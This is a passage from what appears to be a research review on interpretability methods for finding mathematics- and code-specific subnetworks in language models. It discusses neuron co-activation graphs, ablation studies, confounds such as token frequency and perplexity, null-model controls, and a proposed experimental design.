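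In Qwen2.5-3B, masking all ten networks reduced accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative from 84% to 0. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have stopped giving valid answers. This looks like the general breakdown that followed the removal of hubs and of other very active neurons. The method may well have selected similar units, because it keeps those with the largest weights, and units with large outputs tend to have large weights. Liu and colleagues didn't mask the two code networks separately or test any model on mathematics or code after masking, so they didn't test whether the code networks matter more for code than for mathematics.

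*FNF* (2026) used networks of this kind to identify a language model's family. The networks evidently carry considerable information about the model as well as the text.

### Modules that share no neurons

A third way of grouping did yield separate modules for mathematics and programming. In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped all the MLP neurons in instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They grouped texts at the same time, matching each group of neurons with a group of texts on which it was unusually active.

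For each neuron, they averaged its absolute activation over each text and rescaled the averages to show how far each text lay above or below that neuron's usual level. They then sorted neurons and texts into groups to maximise the average rescaled activation of neurons on texts in their own group, multiplied by the harmonic mean of the group sizes. A group's size is its number of neurons multiplied by its number of texts. The harmonic mean favours groups of equal size: it is 50 for two groups of size 50, but 18 for groups of 90 and 10. The algorithm moves one neuron at a time to the group that raises the product most, does the same for texts, and stops when no move helps.

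A separate language model then labelled each group from the texts that activated it most. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it labelled one of five modules "Math & Code". With ten modules, programming and "Mathematics & Physics" were separate, and with 20, programming split further into areas such as debugging and system software. The five-module division thus matches the one in Gemma-2-2b, while the finer divisions suggest that mathematics and code activate somewhat different neurons.

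It is hard to say how different the mathematics and code modules are, because the method imposes the separation. It assigns every neuron to exactly one module, so a neuron equally active on mathematics and code counts toward only one of them. Yu and colleagues also kept only texts that clearly belonged to one of seven categories. A request to solve an equation in Python, which might have activated both modules, would have been excluded.

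The modules are also so large that most of their neurons probably have only a mild preference for their module's texts. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 250,880 MLP neurons, so ten equal modules would contain about 25,000 each. When Armstrong and colleagues compared English, code, Spanish and Chinese in that model, only about 2,900 neurons had a share above 0.60 for any of the four, though those categories differ from the modules' categories.

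Some modules don't correspond to domains. Of five example labels, one was for prompts that assign the model a role, one for short, direct queries, and one for languages other than English. Grouping units without preset categories has the advantage of finding modules that no one comparing mathematics with code would have searched for, such as one for short queries. These labels also show that the form of a prompt can matter more to the grouping than its subject.

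As a check, Yu and colleagues predicted a text's category using only its average activation in each module. With ten modules in the 7-billion-parameter model, and so ten numbers per text, a linear classifier was right on 75% of held-out texts, compared with 71% for modules from K-means, a standard clustering method, and about 14% for guessing. Yu and colleagues didn't ablate the modules, so it remains unknown whether the modules are necessary for their categories.

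### Whole weight matrices as nodes

The match to human categories disappeared with much coarser units. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (Bhandari, Chen and Gao, 2025) used whole weight matrices as nodes in Llama 2 and two models derived from it. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has seven such matrices in each of its 32 layers, or 224 nodes.

The graph edges are based on pruning and skill labels, not co-activation. For each of 174 sets of multiple-choice questions, the researchers deleted the weights that mattered least and recorded the share of each matrix that remained. ChatGPT 3.5 listed the skills that the questions required, such as planning or working memory. Combining the two gave each skill a profile of how much it relies on each matrix. Strong edges join skills that rely on the same matrices, and matrices that support the same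 skills.

Louvain communities of skills were unrelated to the usual cognitive categories, such as memory, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index was between −0.05 and 0.08, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The index was 0.78 in the study of 46 reasoning and language tasks, which grouped tasks by the MLP neurons they used.

Bhandari and colleagues tested the communities of matrices by training them. Training only the matrices that matched a dataset's skills changed the weights most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over training the same number of random matrices. Training all the matrices worked best. They conclude that skills are spread widely through the model.

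This may be right at the level of matrices, but it can't rule out specialised neurons. If every feed-forward block contained 2% code neurons and 2% Chinese neurons, all the blocks would look alike, even if the two sets were completely separate within each block. The skill profiles also blur distinctions, because each one averages over every dataset that requires the skill, and many kinds of questions require reasoning.

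### Interventions on groups of features

The clearest causal results on groups of autoencoder features concern concepts and relations much narrower than a domain. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, used only a handful of prompts to find groups of co-active features for individual countries and for relations such as "capital city". Ablating a group changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying it produced counterfactual answers. Co-activation can therefore identify groups that the model uses. A domain would contain many groups of this size, and these results don't establish whether those groups form a larger unit.

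Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, worked at an intermediate scale, sorting the features of Gemma-2-2b into 270 groups by how strongly various tasks activated them. The group labels include "Contradiction Analysis" and "Key-Concept Retrieval", operations that occur in many subjects. This fits the suggestion that models divide their units by computation more than by topic.

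Suppressing the groups linked to a capability lowered the probability of the right answer more than suppressing unrelated groups did. But Sun, Lu and colleagues decided which groups were linked to a capability partly from the effects of interventions. Unless they tested the links on new examples, some of the difference was a result of how they chose the groups.

### Images and text

He and colleagues computed separate correlation graphs for images and text in vision–language models. Although these two kinds of input might be expected to produce the most different graphs, they found that the connections between the two strengthened sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In the later version of the paper, they describe this shared structure as consolidating with depth around a small set of recurring hubs, and changing those hubs substantially altered the models' output.

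Images and text thus start apart and converge as the model processes them. Part of the early difference must come from the input, because image tokens aren't in the text vocabulary. Mathematics and code start much closer together because they share a vocabulary and many symbols, but a difference between their graphs in early layers could still reflect the tokens. A difference that persisted or grew in the middle layers would be harder to attribute to the tokens.

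### What a graph adds to a list of neurons

Suppose neurons A and B are active only in programs with loops, and C and D only in database queries. All four have the same domain share for code, so a ranking by selectivity would list them together. A graph would connect A with B and C with D, showing two separate groups. It could also show that some "code neurons" are grouped with neurons for equations. That would have been useful to know before masking code neurons and testing the model on school mathematics.

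A graph can also suggest which neurons to ablate together, since neurons that perform the same function often activate together. But a strong edge doesn't mean two neurons are interchangeable, because neurons with different functions can respond to the same tokens.

These advantages depend on which units are the nodes. Rotating the hidden state can create edges between its coordinates without changing the model's outputs. For example, if two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives two coordinates with variances of 2.5 and a covariance of 1.5, so their correlation is 0.6. The same can happen with the block outputs that Liu and colleagues analysed. Training may favour some axes over others, as massive activations in a few coordinates suggest, but communities of coordinates are still less reliable than communities of MLP neurons, because no rotation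 that preserves the outputs can mix MLP neurons.

Autoencoder features don't depend on the axes in this way, but they do depend on the dictionary's size and training texts. If a group for code appeared among both a model's MLP neurons and its autoencoder features on the same texts, it would be much less likely to be a product of either choice of unit. The existing studies can't provide this check because they use different models and texts as well as different units.

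## Telling domain subnetworks apart from general next-token structure

Texts from different domains contain different tokens, so they can produce different graphs even if the model processes them in the same way. The texts may also differ in perplexity, length and layout. A graph that distinguishes code from proofs is therefore evidence of separate subnetworks only after controls rule out these simpler explanations.

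### How digits alone change a graph

As with equals signs in physics and law questions, the frequency of digits alone can change an edge. Suppose two neurons each have an activation of 1 on a digit and 0 on any other token, plus independent noise with a variance of 0.1. If digits make up a share f of the tokens, the neurons' correlation is

ρ = f(1 − f) / (f(1 − f) + 0.1).

This gives 0.16 for a novel with 2% digits and 0.68 for a set of financial accounts with 30% digits, although both neurons function the same way in both texts.

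Now suppose the neurons' noise also has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both rise slightly when a number belongs to a running total. The formula becomes

ρ = (f(1 − f) + 0.1 · 0.5) / (f(1 − f) + 0.1),

which gives 0.58 for the novel and 0.84 for the accounts. To remove the effect of digit frequency, subtract 1 from each activation on a digit and 0 from each activation on other tokens. Only the noise remains, and its correlation is 0.5 in both texts. If it had been 0.5 in the accounts and 0 in the novel, the subtraction would have revealed a real difference in how the neurons work together.

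### False connections in brain imaging

Neuroscientists had the same problem with brain scans. If people see a picture and hear a sound at the same moment, visual and auditory regions both become active, and the correlation between them rises even if neither region influences the other. *Task activations produce spurious but systematic inflation of task functional connectivity estimates* (Cole, Ito et al., 2019) measured how large this effect can be.

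They began with two random series that had a correlation of −0.10 and raised both by 1 during two simulated task blocks. The correlation over the whole series rose to 0.79, but within the blocks it was −0.07. (They give the noise a standard deviation of 1, for which the formula above would yield only about 0.1, so the simulated noise was probably smaller.)

Brain scans track blood flow, which lags neural activity by several seconds. When Cole and colleagues simulated this delay, the correlation reached 0.95, and leaving out the rest periods no longer removed it. Subtracting each series' average response to a task block reduced the correlation to −0.04.

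A larger simulation had 300 brain regions, 100 of which had no connection to the rest. During a simulated task, around 40% of the unconnected pairs showed a significant change in correlation, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Subtracting a response with a standard shape only reduced this to 20%. The method that worked estimated the average response separately at each moment after the start of a task, without assuming any shape. *The Brain's Topographical Organization Shapes Dynamic Interaction Patterns That Support Flexible Behavior* applied this method to real scans, fitting about five time points per trial in its semantic tasks before correlating the remaining signal.

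Without the simulated blood flow, the false-positive rate was only 2%, but Cole and colleagues had analysed only the time within the task blocks, when the stimulation was constant. A text has no constant periods, because the token changes at every step. The 2% rate therefore may not apply to language models, even though their activations have no blood-flow delay.

### Subtracting the average response to each token

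The equivalent remedy for a language model starts with each neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary. Write mᵢ(x) for the average activation of neuron i on token x. The covariance of two neurons then splits into two parts:

Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ) = Cov(mᵢ(x), mⱼ(x)) + average over x of Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ given x).

The first part comes from the mixture of tokens in the text, as in the digit example. The second measures whether the neurons vary together when the token stays the same, for instance from one comma to another. Subtracting mᵢ(x) from every activation before calculating the graph leaves only the second part. The averages should come from a large, separate sample of text, because if they came from the same text, a neuron's activation on a token that occurred only once would equal its average, and subtracting would leave zero.

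Subtracting the response to the current token may not be enough, because attention carries the effect of a digit to later tokens. Researchers could also estimate and subtract the average effect of each of the last few tokens, but including more tokens would eventually remove the domain-specific activity they were looking for. For example, writing a loop can depend on a "for" that appeared three tokens earlier, and using that information is part of processing code.

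A brain responds slightly differently each time it sees the same picture, so some variation remains after subtracting the average response. But a language model produces the same activations whenever it reads the same context, apart from tiny rounding differences, so subtracting the average response to the entire context would leave an empty graph. There is no natural point at which token effects end and processing begins, so the best approach is to repeat the analysis, subtracting the average response to the last one, two, four and eight tokens, and report how quickly the difference between domains shrinks.

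This control can also hide a real subnetwork. If a set of neurons responded only to Python keywords, and the model needed them to write Python, subtracting the keyword averages would remove their edges. A difference that remains after the subtraction is evidence of something beyond token frequencies, but finding no difference doesn't rule out a subnetwork.

Shuffled text is a cruder control that requires no averages. Researchers would shuffle a text's tokens at random and run the model on the result. This preserves the token counts but destroys the syntax and the argument. If a probe separated shuffled code from shuffled proofs as well as it separated the originals, token counts could explain its accuracy. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, since a model may process nonsense differently from ordinary text.

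### Perplexity, length and format

Graphs predict perplexity well. In the January revision, Zheng and colleagues report an R² of 0.85 to 0.86 for linear probes on the graphs of three small models, and 0.89 to 0.91 for nonlinear probes. Probes on average activations reached only 0.39 to 0.43. This complicates the study of domains, because any two domains that differ in perplexity will also differ in their graphs. If the logarithm of perplexity were two standard deviations higher for proofs than for code, a probe that recovered perplexity perfectly and nothing else would classify 84% of texts correctly.

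To exclude this explanation, researchers could pair each code text with a proof that has nearly the same perplexity under the same model. But the matched texts may be unusual. If code typically has a perplexity of 4 and proofs 8, most pairs will combine code that is harder to predict than usual with proofs that are easier.

Two texts can also have the same perplexity but different spreads of token probabilities. If a model gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. It is also 4 if half the tokens have a probability of 1 and the other half have a probability of 1/16. Code, with its predictable brackets and unpredictable names, is closer to the second case. A stricter match would therefore compare the spread as well as the perplexity.

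Length is easier to control because every text can have exactly 512 tokens. Researchers can also leave the first token out of the graph, since its massive activations may themselves create edges.

Prompt format can also affect activations in less obvious ways. In a pilot experiment, Armstrong and colleagues gave their models complete multiple-choice questions and found that activations at the final token clustered by the letter the model was about to choose rather than by the question's content. They then removed the answer choices. Line breaks and indentation could similarly make code and prose cluster by layout rather than content. Recipes and poems would be useful controls because they also have short lines but are unrelated to programming.

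### Random labels

A probe may succeed because it has enough capacity to memorise its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this for probes that predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. A control task assigns every word a fixed random label, so "walk" might always be labelled an adjective. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang subtract the probe's accuracy on the control task from its accuracy on the real task and call the difference selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a neuron. In predicting parts of speech, linear probes were about as accurate as multi-layer probes but had higher selectivity.

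One weakness of control tasks is that a simple lookup table can nearly solve them, as *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel et al., 2020) pointed out. The table returns the label a word had in the training set, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of test words are new and 80% of those don't have the most common label, the table is right 1 − 0.05 · 0.8 = 96% of the time.

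*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also found that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the same probes were applied to a model with random weights. Control-task accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily the probe can recognise words in the activations, so it doesn't measure the probe's capacity alone.

Graph probing needs a different version, because each graph summarises a whole text and there is no word to label. Researchers could label each software repository and mathematics paper A or B at random, cut them into excerpts, and divide the excerpts between training and test sets. A probe that recognised a repository by its variable names would label its test excerpts correctly even though the labels are random. If the probe scored 75% on random labels and 90% on code versus proofs, much of the 90% could come from recognising documents. Keeping all the excerpts of a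 document on the same side of the split should prevent this and bring the score on random labels down to 50%.

### Untrained networks

The simplest test of whether training produced a pattern is to look for it in an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The paper argues that interpretability methods can produce similar false positives, and that researchers should test them against explicit null models, which are versions of the network that lack the mechanism in question.

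Its own experiments show how much the choice of baseline matters. Linear probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model from Google, predicted whether a film review was positive or negative much better than guessing. The paper repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and no layer of the trained model did significantly better than the random copies. When the probes predicted parts of speech instead, only the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than the random copies.

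These comparisons use a simple p-value:

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1),

where B is the number of null models. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, it is 1/21, just below 0.05.

The formula also applies to random sets of neurons in an ablation. Armstrong and colleagues used one random mask per model, so their smallest possible p-value would be 1/2. This limit hardly matters for a loss increase of 8.58 nats on Chinese text, but it matters for differences of a few questions on a mathematics test.

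One of the paper's experiments used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The token embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through layers with random weights gave about 0.38. On the same model and places, Zheng and colleagues report 0.51 for a linear probe on average activations and 0.63 for a linear probe on graphs. The two studies trained their probes differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of the information about location comes from the names themselves. Zheng and colleagues don't report results for graphs from random layers, so it is unknown how much of the graph's advantage comes from learned connectivity.

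An untrained network works better as a baseline for domains than for perplexity, because whether a text is code doesn't depend on the model. An untrained network still gives different tokens different activations, so its graphs would probably identify code far more often than chance, and the useful measure is how much better the trained network does than the untrained one. A second baseline, as in the experiment on places, would keep the trained embeddings and randomise only the layers to show what the trained layers add.

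### Rotated and rewired graphs

Randomizing the weights changes the whole network. Two other null models keep the trained activations and test whether a result depends on particular neurons or on particular connections.

The first test applies a random rotation to the hidden state before calculating the graph. A linear probe on covariances could compensate perfectly by rotating its weights in the same way, but a probe on correlations could compensate only approximately, because correlations also rescale each coordinate. If the correlation probe identified code about as well after the rotation, the information would lie in the overall shape of the activations rather than in connections between specific coordinates. Graph probing could still recognise domains, but its edges couldn't be used to pick out "code neurons".

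The second rewires the graph while preserving each neuron's strength, the sum of its edge weights. Here is one step with four neurons:

| Edge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B–C | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C–D | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D–A | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Each neuron loses 0.2 on one edge and gains 0.2 on another, so A's total stays at 0.7 and B's at 0.8. After many such steps, only the neurons' strengths remain from the original graph. If a probe could still distinguish code from proofs, it would need only each neuron's total correlation with the others, not which neurons it correlates with.

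However, rewiring is a poor baseline for claims about communities. Two neurons that both correlate strongly with a third must also correlate with each other, and rewiring ignores this constraint. Almost any real correlation graph will therefore look more tightly grouped than its rewired version. To test whether a community is specific to code, one would compare it with communities in graphs computed on other text.

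### Code and proofs in two notations

The controls so far exclude explanations one at a time. A better-designed set of texts could exclude several at once by separating what a text is about from how it is written. One half would contain algorithms, each written both in Python and in English. For example, the Python program

`best = xs[0]`
`for x in xs:`
`    if x > best: best = x`

corresponds to "Take the first number as the best so far. Go through the list, and whenever a number is larger, make it the new best." The other half would contain theorems with their proofs, each in Lean and in English:

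`theorem t (a b c : Nat) (h : a ∣ b) (k : b ∣ c) : a ∣ c := Nat.dvd_trans h k`

In English, this is "If a divides b and b divides c, then a divides c, because divisibility is transitive." The real items would have to be longer, since a correlation over 20 tokens is mostly noise.

A third group of texts would use digits, brackets and abbreviations about as often as Python and Lean do, but would contain no algorithms or proofs. Researchers could select these passages from bibliographies, records of chess games and tables of sports results. The last group would be ordinary prose.

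The graph's nodes should be MLP neurons, because each hidden-state coordinate mixes contributions from too many neurons. The graph should also cover several layers. Armstrong and colleagues found that code-selective neurons were spread fairly evenly across the layers, while those for Spanish and Chinese were concentrated near the end. A graph of a single middle layer would miss most of a code subnetwork spread out this way.

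### Defining domain topology

With these texts, one can define what would count as a connectivity pattern of a domain. Write aᵢⱼ(s) for the edge between neurons i and j in text s, calculated after subtracting the average response to each token. Then fit

aᵢⱼ(s) = gᵢⱼ + bᵢⱼ · log PPL(s) + Nᵢⱼ(notation of s) + Dᵢⱼ(domain of s) + error.

Here g is the general graph common to all the texts, b is the effect of perplexity, and N is the effect of writing formally or in English. The domain topology of code is D(code), the part of its graph that the other terms don't account for. Length needs no term if all the texts are equally long.

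Suppose that, after the adjustment for perplexity, one edge has these average values:

| | Formal notation | English |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Theorems | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The edge is 0.20 stronger in formal notation than in English in both domains, and 0.10 stronger for algorithms than for theorems in both notations. Only the 0.10 difference belongs to the domain topology. If its strength were instead 0.40 for Python and 0.10 everywhere else, the edge would be specific to Python and would not be evidence about algorithms in general.

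The general graph g should include ordinary prose and the texts with matched symbols. If researchers averaged only the graphs from algorithms and theorems, any structure that served both would become part of g, and they couldn't detect a subnetwork that mathematics and code share but other text doesn't use.

If all code has a lower perplexity than all proofs, the fit can't separate the effect of perplexity from the effect of domain, so the two sets of texts need to overlap in perplexity. Even a large, reliable D describes only how activity varies together. To test whether the model depends on the neurons involved, researchers would rank them by the total size of their edges in D and ablate the highest-ranked ones.

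### Transfer across notation

In the transfer test, one probe is trained to tell algorithms in Python from theorems in Lean, then tested on English descriptions of both. Another is trained on the English descriptions and tested on the Python and Lean. The test items should be algorithms and theorems that the probe hasn't seen in either form. A probe that relied on Python keywords would fail on the English descriptions, while one that relied on something common to all algorithms would succeed.

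Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested whether classifiers that predict a model's errors in one domain also work in others. In five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained classifiers on MLP neurons to predict wrong answers in one of six domains, including law, finance and code, then tested each classifier on all six. The probability that a classifier ranked a random wrong answer above a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing, averaged 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that errors in different domains involve different neurons.

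The gap is large and appeared in every model, but it may have other causes. Each domain came from a single dataset with its own task and format, so a classifier trained on finance could have failed on law because the task or format changed. The classifiers also selected quite different neurons when Vaddi and Vaddi retrained them on the same domain with another random seed (average Jaccard overlap 0.467). Many neurons probably carry similar information, and a classifier needs only some of them. Poor transfer between domains is therefore weak evidence that the model uses separate neurons for them.

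For algorithms and theorems, a fair baseline would be transfer between two sources in the same notation, such as Python from textbooks and Python from programming contests. If accuracy fell as much between those sources as between Python and English, notation would explain little of the drop.

### Ablation in both directions

To show that code neurons and proof neurons have different roles, ablating the code neurons must raise the loss more on Python than on Lean, and ablating the proof neurons must do the reverse. The first result alone could occur because Python is more sensitive to any damage. Suppose any ablation raises the loss three times as much on Python as on Lean. Ablating the code neurons might then add 1.5 nats on Python and 0.5 on Lean, which looks like specialisation, but ablating the proof neurons would have the same effect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large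 Language Models* compares its four domains in both directions, but it treats arithmetic and code as one domain.

Four hypotheses make different predictions for these tests, assuming that the controls for tokens, perplexity and length are in place:

| Hypothesis | Transfer between notations | Two-way ablation | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General structure only | Near chance | No set harms any domain or notation selectively | A set harms one domain or notation far more than random sets do |
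| Subnetworks for notation | Near chance | Python neurons harm Python but spare English algorithms; Lean neurons harm Lean but spare English proofs | Both sets do as much harm in English |
| Separate subnetworks for code and mathematics | Well above chance both ways | Code neurons harm algorithms in both notations and spare proofs; proof neurons do the reverse | Each set harms both domains equally, or only one notation |
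| One subnetwork for code and mathematics | Near chance | Either set harms algorithms and proofs in both notations but spares other text | Each set spares the other domain |

Three of the hypotheses predict poor transfer, so only ablation can distinguish them. Good transfer would also be inconclusive, since it would show only that the domain is decodable in both notations. A mixed result is quite possible, because a model could have some neurons for Python syntax, others for arithmetic in any notation, and no further division. The table's predictions would then hold for some sets of neurons and fail for others, and the size of each effect would matter more than which hypothesis fit best.

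Researchers should compare the set under test with at least 20 random sets of neurons, each with the same total activity on the target domain as the tested set. They should also try several set sizes, because the separation between domains can shrink as the sets grow. Armstrong and colleagues measured the damage from ablation at six sizes, from 0.5% to 20% of all neurons.

Ablating neurons can leave the output unchanged even when the model uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example with two neurons, A and B, which both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Setting just one neuron to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the signal. But setting A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output from 0 to 1. Before concluding that a set of code neurons is unnecessary, researchers should therefore replace the set's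 activations with those from a different program and check whether the output changes. If it does, the model uses the neurons but has others that can replace them.

The failure could also come from the graph. If neurons chosen by domain topology had no selective effect but a set of the same size chosen by attribution patching did, a domain subnetwork would exist and graph probing would have missed it. The June 2025 conjecture requires both that the model have specialised neurons and that its connectivity help to find them.

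### Which controls the existing studies ran

The last column lists the test missing from each study that would have been most useful for the question about mathematics and code. The studies had different aims, so a missing test isn't necessarily a fault.

| Study | Controls | Most relevant missing test |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Activation probe; random and highly active neurons in hub ablation | Token counts, perplexity and length in the subject test |
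| Armstrong and colleagues | No answer choices; always-active neurons excluded; one random mask per model | Mathematics as a domain of its own |
| *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* | Minimal pairs; prompt similarity; weak baseline model; three kinds of ablation | Arithmetic against code |
| Zhou and colleagues | Only tokens common to all samples; random removal | Each domain's neurons on other domains |
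| Kisako and colleagues | Same arithmetic in symbols and words; spelling-out task | Code |
| Christ and colleagues | Weights important for other text excluded; random weights | Code |
| Yin and colleagues | Same problems in five languages; random removal | Ordinary prose and mathematics |
| Naganna and colleagues | Same sums in three notations; random neurons | Ordinary prose |
| Li and colleagues | Shuffled labels; random directions; five affinity measures | Ablation |
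| Liu and colleagues | Random units masked | Mathematics and code after masking |
| Yu and colleagues | Standard clustering method; held-out texts | Ablation |
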